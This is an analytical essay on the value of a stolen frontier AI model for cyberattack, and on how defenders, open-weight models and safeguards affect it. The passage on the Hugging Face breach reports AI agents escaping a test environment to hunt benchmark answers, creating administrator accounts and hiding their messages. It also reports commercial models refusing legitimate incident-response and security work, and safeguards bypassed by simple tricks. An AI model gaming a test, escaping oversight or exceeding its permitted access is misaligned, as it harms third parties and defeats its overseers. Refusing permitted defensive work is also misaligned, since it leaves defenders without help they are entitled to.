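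The age of the stolen model also affects whether the thief can exploit the flaws it finds. In a test by Anthropic, Opus 4.6 and Mythos each made 250 attempts to exploit known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Help Net Security reports that Opus succeeded twice and Mythos 181 times. The test left out the sandbox and other protections, and no outsider has repeated it. Still, it suggests a thief who copied Opus in February would have found flaws much more easily than they could exploit them. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues called this gap an advantage for defenders and predicted it wouldn't last long, and Mythos closed much of it a month later.

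### Software with fewer defenders

According to Clubic, GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more serious than people had thought. If Mozilla had put off fixing any of them because it underestimated their severity, a thief with the same model could have exploited them in the meantime.

Unfixed flaws are a much larger problem outside Firefox. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the open-source flaws it had reported by early November. Suppose the defenders' newer model again finds 380 of the stolen model's 400 flaws, but maintainers fix only 12% of them and users install 90% of those fixes. That leaves the thief with 359 flaws. A model that found all 400 would lower the number only to 357, while fixing half of the 380 would lower it to 229.

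Fixing the worst flaws first reduces the danger, but maintainers can't reliably identify them from the model's ratings. Help Net Security reports a review of 27 published flaws from Anthropic's search. Mythos had rated eight critical, and only one kept that rating after outside scoring and the maintainers' assessments. The model had overrated 13 flaws in all and underrated one. For instance, it had rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

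Echo, the software security company that compiled this review, also surveyed more than 80 senior security leaders in the United States in July. Asked about the biggest barrier to making their software supply safer, 37% said they detected more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to invest in more detection next. Echo sells products in this area, but the answers match what open-source maintainers have said.

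The argument from Firefox fails for software that nobody scans. Many companies run programs that a former employee wrote, and many offices still use devices that their makers no longer support. A newer model doesn't help if nobody runs it on that code, and the thief's old copy can still find all 400 flaws for as long as the software stays in use.

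## Whether a thief can keep a stolen model current: the AI 2027 scenario

The argument from Firefox assumes the thief's model doesn't change after the theft, but a state that can steal a frontier model may also employ people who can improve it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast of what such a state would do, written as a month-by-month story in which China steals an American model. The story draws on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, so it shows what well-informed people found plausible in April 2025, but it can't show what a real thief would achieve.

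### The theft of Agent-2

In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, leads the field, and its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese spies may get only one chance at OpenBrain's weights, so China's leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for a better model. They wait and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is a little worse at hacking than the best humans, but its owner can run thousands of copies at once. OpenBrain notices the theft almost immediately, and by March it has Agent-3.

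*AI 2027* focuses mostly on what the stolen copy of Agent-2 does for China's own AI research. Agent-2 triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, the methods that turn compute into ability. DeepCent wants the same benefit, but it has a mix of chips that work poorly together. Within about a month, according to a footnote, the stolen model helps DeepCent use its chips almost as efficiently as American companies use theirs, but OpenBrain still has twice the compute. By August, DeepCent has trained its copy further and is advancing at half OpenBrain's pace.

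By then DeepCent's lag has shrunk from six months to two, but each month contains far more progress. In early 2026 AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast, so a six-month lag is worth about nine months of ordinary human research. In the summer of 2027 the speed-up grows from 10 times to 25 times, so a two-month lag is worth between 20 and 50 months. By AI 2027's figures, DeepCent is further behind in ability six months after the theft than it was the year before.

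These figures depend on AI speeding up AI research, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast is much less well grounded for the period after 2026, which includes the theft. In the story, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers arrives in March 2027. In July 2025 they moved their median date for such a system a year and a half later. In November they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians had been somewhat later. At a slower pace, OpenBrain wouldn't have a better model a month after the theft, so the stolen copy would stay current for longer, but it would also help DeepCent's research less.

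### Ways to improve the copy

#### More training

The thief could train the copy further on security tasks. This takes chips, engineers who have trained large models before, and many practice problems that a computer can grade, such as known software flaws paired with tests that check whether an exploit works.

The progress of Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, suggests how fast a competent company can add this skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The model scored 24% and never wrote an exploit that could run an attacker's own code. By September Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. In an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano,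 Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the new model could build complete exploits on its own.

CAISI (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at only $105 million, which a state could easily match. The case doesn't show what further training alone can do, because some of the improvement may have come from a new base model or from distillation, which American agencies accuse Z.ai of. But a thief would start from a much stronger model than GLM-5.2.

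#### A better harness

A thief with programmers and test machines can improve the harness without training the model. Mozilla used its own harness to find many flaws in Firefox with a model that Anthropic had already used on the browser for two weeks. A thief can also combine the stolen model with others. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested open-weight models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM 5.1, but the two together did better than either alone because they approached the problems differently.

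However, a harness may not make up for lacking the next generation of model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new range that is much harder than The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had usually completed The Last Ones, never solved the new range. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. A thief who had copied Sol in July would have held one of the best models in the world for about two months. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI thinks better software around the models, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the results, so Sol might still solve the range.

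#### The thief's own research

In *AI 2027*, the stolen model is mainly useful for helping its new owner build a better one, which requires a laboratory already close to the frontier. Russia's spies regularly steal American research secrets, but Russia gains little from them because it has no major AI project of its own.

Banerjee thinks a thief gains most from a model that its developer uses internally but hasn't released. If such a model made research five times faster, a country that was behind could use it to take the lead. He adds that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal research secrets when asked. A commenter on his post doubted that developers train models on such material. This use of a stolen model remains the most speculative, since there is no known theft to study.

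#### Distilling newer models

The thief could also distil newer public models into the copy as long as it has working accounts. This may not make the copy much better at attacking, because developers' filters block the most useful answers.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but scored 32% on the Chrome flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76% with their filters off. Those models wrote exploits that could run an attacker's code in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 wrote none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as an explanation. If Moonshot distilled Claude, as the White House science adviser alleges, it would have collected many examples of ordinary programming and very few of attacks. But Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 less on exploits, and Z.ai had a much better result two months later.

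A thief has an advantage over an ordinary copier because the stolen weights already contain the skills that the filters hide. Newer public models could teach the stolen copy to plan and program better, which could help with long attacks. AISI says it can't tell whether models that get stuck on its ranges lack security skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

#### Stealing again

A second theft would bring the thief fully up to date. In *AI 2027*, the American government tightens security after the first theft, and by August China has lost its last spy and has to train its own models. Banerjee also thinks a thief might get only one chance, but he wouldn't be surprised if it got many, because security is hard.

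Whether a thief can keep a stolen model current depends largely on whether the developer notices the theft. OpenBrain detects it as the data leaves, while F5's intruder had long-term access before F5 found out. A thief who stayed hidden could take every new version, leaving the defenders with almost no advantage from their newer models.

### How soon free models catch up

The thief can leave the copy as it is and wait until somebody publishes the weights of a model that is just as good. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short security tasks as the best models released four months earlier, and about as well on simulated networks as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it tested fewer networks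 than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot was about to publish, narrowed the gap further that month. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts; Mythos Preview had completed it three times in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, five short of Mythos. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found it far more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long attacks but credited it with no verified solutions on a harder set.

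Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about models with weak safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a less dramatic result from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's combined index of several security tests puts GLM-5.3 where the closed models stood six to seven months earlier, which would be before the Mythos announcement. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in general ability.

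| Measured by | Open-weight model | Type of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Security | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of security tests | 6 to 7 |

*AI 2027* did well on this point, since it put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026.

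A frontier model stolen on its release day would therefore stay better than any free model for roughly four to seven months. A thief who stole it before release would have longer: Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview in February, so a copy made then might have stayed ahead until GLM-5.3 appeared in late summer. A thief who copied a model that had been on sale for three months would have one to four months left.

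The lag also varies with the difficulty of the task. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED story from November, describes tests by the evaluation company Vals on two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder test, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

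#### How far behind a thief can fall

Suppose open-weight models stay six months behind the newest model. A state that steals nothing is always six months behind too. A thief who copies the newest model on its release day starts with no lag but falls another month behind every month. After six months, the thief can switch to an open-weight model and fall no further behind. Over the first year, the thief's average lag is 4.5 months instead of six. Stealing again after six months would reduce the average to three.

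This limits the argument from Firefox. The defenders' lead over a stolen copy keeps growing, but their lead over the thief stops growing at about six months. To stay safe, they have to fix the flaws that the stolen model could find, then keep fixing those that each new open-weight model can find, preferably before its developer publishes it.

### When everyone has an equal model

Banerjee argues that stolen weights aren't worth much to a buyer because the lag is so short. That may reassure the developer, but the short lag also means that criminals who could never have stolen a frontier model can now download an equally capable one.

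They can do so cheaply. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Breunig's figure of $12,500 for a Mythos run of the same length now looks much too high, because it amounts to charging every token at Mythos's output price. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the price of the Firefox exploits mentioned earlier, which GLM-5.3 wrote for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

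Defenders can download the same models. A small software company that Anthropic never invited to join Glasswing can use one to search its code on its own machines, without showing the code to anyone. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, told WIRED that low prices help companies test their own systems, according to Mediafax. But the company gets the model on the same day as criminals, so it has no head start. If it has engineers who can fix what the model finds, it will probably be better off within months. An abandoned program has no one to fix it, so the model's release only brings it more attackers.

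### Who stays ahead

Defenders' best hope in *AI 2027* is that their side has more compute and keeps building better models. The results on Zero Energy and on the Chrome flaws support this, since in both tests the newest American models did things that slightly older or open ones couldn't. There is also some evidence that a better model helps defenders in practice. Mediafax reproduces a post summarising a study of 13 large companies that had early access to Mythos Preview. The number of flaws they disclosed rose by about 120% relative to 267 Chinese technology firms, which couldn't use the model, and by about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China. The second comparison is probably fairer, because those firms are more like the 13.

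The lead in compute may be less secure than it looks, because the White House science adviser also alleges that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips under American export controls. The lead also helps mostly with building the next model. DeepCent's shortage of compute slows its research, but a few hundred chips are enough for a serious search for flaws.

*AI 2027* only partly supports the opposite view, that a thief with good researchers gets more out of a theft than the model itself, because DeepCent ends up further behind in ability despite its researchers. China also may not gain most from a theft, because the countries best able to build on a stolen model are those whose own companies would soon have matched it anyway. The theft saves them around half a year.

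Half a year could still matter a great deal, because a thief can use that time to break into networks. Fixing a vulnerability doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to get in, and the intruder may stay long after other models have caught up with the stolen one.

#### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more optimistic about defence. He argues that defensive technology can hold against a stronger attacker if enough people have it. He mainly discusses the later part of the scenario, in which a superintelligent AI turns on humanity. He examines the means it might use, including hacking, and concludes that its victory is "far from a slam dunk".

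*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the AIs would have to build those defences themselves. If all the best AIs were allied against people, they could build bad defences or none. On this view, Buterin's argument needs a world in which power is spread among many more parties than in *AI 2027*. That is a serious problem for his argument about superintelligence but a much smaller one for theft, because the thief doesn't control the defenders' models and several companies and open-source projects are building defences independently.

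Firefox provides some support for Buterin, since Mozilla's block on one route out of the sandbox protected every user who updated.

Zero Energy is a more direct test, and the result is worse for him. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The range has many of the protections a careful company would install, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, automatic protection on its computers and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI did not deliberately build in a route to the target. GPT-6.2 Astra still took control of the research network, in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a cost of $168.

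Several things made this easier than it should have been. A router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, an important Windows protection was turned off, and the systems lacked the latest patches. The range also had no security staff or AI system to respond to the intrusion, so the models had all the time they needed.

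## Live attack and defence: a controlled contest and the Hugging Face breach

On a real network, unlike on Zero Energy, staff or security software may notice an intruder and respond. If both sides have the same model, the outcome also depends on how quickly each acts and how much of the network each can see and change.

### Both sides on the same machines

In a capture the flag contest, players break into a computer to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had AI agents attack and defend in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform. Two teams received identical Linux machines with known kinds of weakness. Each team ran two agents on Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack the other team's machine and one to defend its own. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's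 network address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and a team lost points whenever its machine's services stopped working.

| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept every service running and had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

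The defenders patched flaws almost twice as often as the attackers broke in, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. But 14 of the 25 teams that patched something didn't keep their services fully available. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the services running, the defenders' lead disappeared.

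Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter result as near-parity, but with only 46 teams, the data are also compatible with a sizeable advantage for either side. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'.

The match results also show that one patch may achieve little. Attackers got into the machines of 8 of the 25 teams that patched something, and 5 of the 21 that patched nothing. These numbers are too small to compare closely, but patching plausibly didn't help more because both sides used the same model, so a machine whose flaws the defender could easily find was also easy to attack. The defender may have patched one flaw after the attacker had used it, or left another open.

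The conditions were fairly close to those after a theft, since both sides had the same model and similar software around it. Computing cost only about $4 per team per match, so it hardly limited either side. However, the defenders knew that an attack was starting, which a real company seldom does. The short matches probably held back the attackers more than the defenders, because a full takeover takes several steps, and only one team managed it. People also had to redirect agents that got stuck.

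The platform closed in June 2025, so the experiment can't show what 2026 models would do. Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software, took part in the research, which recommends that software to defenders.

Two reports from early 2026 describe contests with newer models, but under different rules. In *RvB* (2026), the attacking agent writes a report on each successful break-in, including how to repeat it. The defending agent, which runs on Gemini 3.0 Flash, receives this report and the program's source code, and can retry a failed patch up to three times. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the same approach with GPT-5.2, Qwen3-max and two Gemini 3 models. It also counts "fake" defences, in which the attack fails only because the patch broke the service. Both designs suit a company testing its own systems, but not a real theft, in which the defender would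 get no report from the attacker.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit writing, with its usual security filters off. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's answers.

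For Hugging Face, this was much like an attack with a stolen model. The intruder had frontier models without filters, and the developer didn't cut it off during the attack. But nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they seem to have avoided doing damage. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira found the models had sent every destructive command to the company's cloud only as a simulation. A hostile state could have executed the same commands.

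#### From the first signals to the shutdown

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions the attacker took between 9 and 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers that day. In under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

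Hugging Face was already using language models to separate serious alerts from the daily noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with flagging the break-in. Its detailed report of 27 July was more critical. According to noze's summary, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face did not treat them urgently enough or connect them in time. The security team cut the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July.

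The company then closed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, which made up roughly a third of its infrastructure according to SANS's *SEC536*. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, since an attack that takes only 13 hours of a weekend can be over before Monday.

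Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the intruder reached was five datasets that appeared to concern the tests. The company also used its network records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database. But Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that such a finding doesn't mean nothing left the network. OpenAI reported that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, so Hugging Face, like F5, lost the secrecy of some of its source code.

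#### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had taken to know which credentials to replace. The agents had scrambled their messages, and a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that a fuller analysis found. If the company had relied on the simple search, it might have left many of the stolen credentials in use.

Hugging Face first sent the logs to frontier models through commercial services. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini quotes the later report as saying that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work". The published summaries name no OpenAI model among those that refused.

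The company switched to a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says AI agents then finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Its disclosure doesn't give the time it lost to the refusals. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company, which would be a good reason to do this even if no commercial model refused.

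Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the full log, and the attack ended after the security team cut the network access. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* gives the model too much credit by describing Hugging Face as using it to rein in the attacker. The refusals hindered the investigation, but there is no evidence that they prolonged the intrusion.

GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier, so Hugging Face reconstructed the attack with a weaker model than the attacker's. It could do this partly because it had the logs, and reconstructing an attack from logs is probably easier than carrying one out on an unfamiliar network. A defender may not need a model as capable as the attacker's for every part of the response.

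### Advantages inside the defenders' network

#### Logs

OpenAI's response shows that good logs aren't enough. Its monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server that supplied software to the tests. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed the security tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

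OpenAI did not connect its models with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended it. OpenAI had some of the world's best models and records of much of what the agents did, but it missed early signals that, by its own account, could have led to a faster response. The delay came from how people judged the alerts they received.

#### Control of configuration

A defender can list every account on its network and what each is allowed to do, while an intruder has to discover this from outside or by breaking in. Hugging Face hadn't made full use of that advantage. A setup error had given one account far too many rights, so its stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several groups of machines.

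OpenAI recommends that companies continually use their own AI agents to try to break through their defences. A defender with the same model as the thief could run much the same attack first, starting with knowledge the thief lacks. The defender could also correct a mistaken permission without waiting for an outside software maker's patch. For a company with staff to act on the results, this may be one of the best uses of a model that the thief also has.

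#### The power to shut systems down

The owner of a network can disconnect machines or cancel accounts, and an intruder can't prevent this without gaining control of the relevant systems. On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. It also disabled 311 storage areas that the models had used to exchange messages. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its own systems a week earlier by cutting off access.

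A shutdown is less useful to an organisation that can't tolerate an outage. OpenAI could stop a test without interrupting service to customers, but a hospital may have to keep an infected system running while staff look for another way to treat patients. The defending agents in the capture-the-flag matches faced a small version of this problem, because they lost points when their repairs stopped a service.

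The defenders also have to remove everything that would let the intruder return. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model found secret keys left by the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the software server without having to repeat the original break-in. A thief who had copied such keys to private storage could try them again months later.

### Advantages for the attacker

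An attacker can choose when to begin, and might pick a Saturday if the target company has few staff at weekends. About two-thirds of the OpenAI agents' recorded actions fell on the weekend of 11 and 12 July, though the agents had no known reason to prefer a weekend. A thief could choose a weekend deliberately, or wait for a holiday or the days just after a software maker publishes a fix.

The attacker can also choose the easiest way in, including one created by somebody else's mistake. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. They also launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet without a password. Hugging Face could cancel its users' credentials but had no control over how Modal's customer set up its software.

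Failure does less harm to an attacker than to a defender. According to Forlini, most of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face achieved nothing, but the rest were enough to breach it. In the capture-the-flag experiment, 33 of 46 attacking agents never got in and lost no points for trying. A defending agent's failed patch could leave its machine open, break a service, or both.

Failed attempts can help the defenders, because each may leave a trace. The agents failed thousands of times in a few days, which gave Hugging Face many chances to notice them, and better alerts might have let it stop them on Saturday. To avoid notice, a thief would have to try fewer things and wait longer between them, losing some of the speed that makes an AI attacker dangerous.

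Defenders can also set up their systems so that an attacker has to succeed several times instead of once. OpenAI advises companies to use separate protections that don't all fail together. A thief who uses an exploit to get onto one machine then still has other protections to get past, and each further attempt gives the defenders another chance to respond.

### Filters, vetting and suspensions

A provider's filters restrict lawful users but not a thief running a stolen copy. Hugging Face ran into this problem after an attacker had already got in. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the leader of another team describes the same problem in routine work. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's security requests, and Fable's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker. Refusals like these could delay the discovery of a flaw.

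Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that limits on legitimate defenders create an "asymmetric disadvantage" while attackers can still get capable models. Clem Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called for all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. His company benefits when more people use open models. Hugging Face's original disclosure was milder and said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

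#### Who can get fewer restrictions

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their restrictions for security teams they have vetted. After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and helped it use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. This helped with the repairs, but Hugging Face had needed a less restricted model a week earlier. OpenAI invites other defenders to apply, and those who may need the programme in an emergency should apply before one happens.

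Anthropic's restrictions have changed since the breach. CNA reports that in July Fable 5 redirected security questions to an older model. Vetted teams have had wider access since October, but in the test described earlier the filters still blocked most tasks at the lowest level. A team can therefore pass Anthropic's checks and still lack the access it needs.

Vetting also favours organisations that can prove who they are and what they defend. A large bank has lawyers and a security department to handle an application, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may have neither and still has to apply, unlike a thief with a stolen model.

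#### The June suspension

Even approved defenders can lose a model suddenly. Signal IA Rouge (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide because people might trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic complied but warned that the same reasoning could block any future frontier model. Towards AI's *TAI #209* also reports that the government took Fable 5 offline soon after its launch. Both accounts are secondary, so they are weak evidence of the order's exact legal grounds.

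The suspension of Fable didn't last long, since Hugging Face was able to try the model in mid-July. Defenders may also have kept access to older models that the accounts don't include in the order, such as Mythos Preview. But a company that relied on one of the suspended models for its security work would have had to find another immediately, while a thief who had stolen the weights before the order could have kept using them throughout.

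The order also couldn't withdraw what Fable had already produced. A government can cut off a model's lawful customers more easily than it can remove copies of the model's answers. Signal IA Rouge reports that two groups had collected 953 records of Fable's work, including its reasoning, and published them on Hugging Face. It predicts that other developers will train models on them. The collection is tiny compared with the millions of exchanges in the alleged distillation campaigns, so it probably couldn't transfer much of Fable's ability.

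#### The case for keeping the limits

The strictest filters would make sense if the only goal were to stop strangers from misusing a hosted model. CNA notes that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by pretending to do defensive work. Removing the filters for anyone who claims to be a defender would make this trick even easier. Removing the filters would also give every paying customer an unfiltered model, while a theft gives one only to the thief and anyone the thief shares it with.

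The Hugging Face breach is also evidence that safeguards help, because OpenAI had turned many of them off. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when run with the instructions and software that ordinary customers use. It also says its customer filters would have flagged the dangerous work. OpenAI ran these tests itself and has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safer than its experiments, but the results are still a good reason not to let every lawful user run a model without restrictions.

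Safeguards needn't make a model much worse at other work. Towards AI reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 88% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards. Safeguards hinder security teams much more, because their legitimate requests often look like an attacker's.

Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told CNA that developers should control who gets which capabilities rather than block everyone or remove the safeguards. His proposal fits the evidence better than Delangue's call to lift restrictions for all defenders, provided approval comes before an emergency and covers the work defenders do. Developers could also give wider access for analysing an existing attack than for building a new one. The two tasks can be hard to separate, since investigators may need to reproduce an exploit to understand it.

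Filters also become less useful as free models catch up. If anyone can download a model that performs a task, blocking the same task on a commercial model does little to stop determined attackers but still inconveniences defenders. Developers could therefore relax restrictions on older capabilities while keeping them on those that only the newest models have.

Hugging Face advises defenders to test a capable model on their own machines before they need it. It can keep working when a provider refuses a request or a government suspends a service. But it may be months behind the frontier, and a small company may lack the hardware or staff to run it. Defenders that can afford it may want both vetted access to the best commercial models for routine searches and an open-weight model ready for an emergency.
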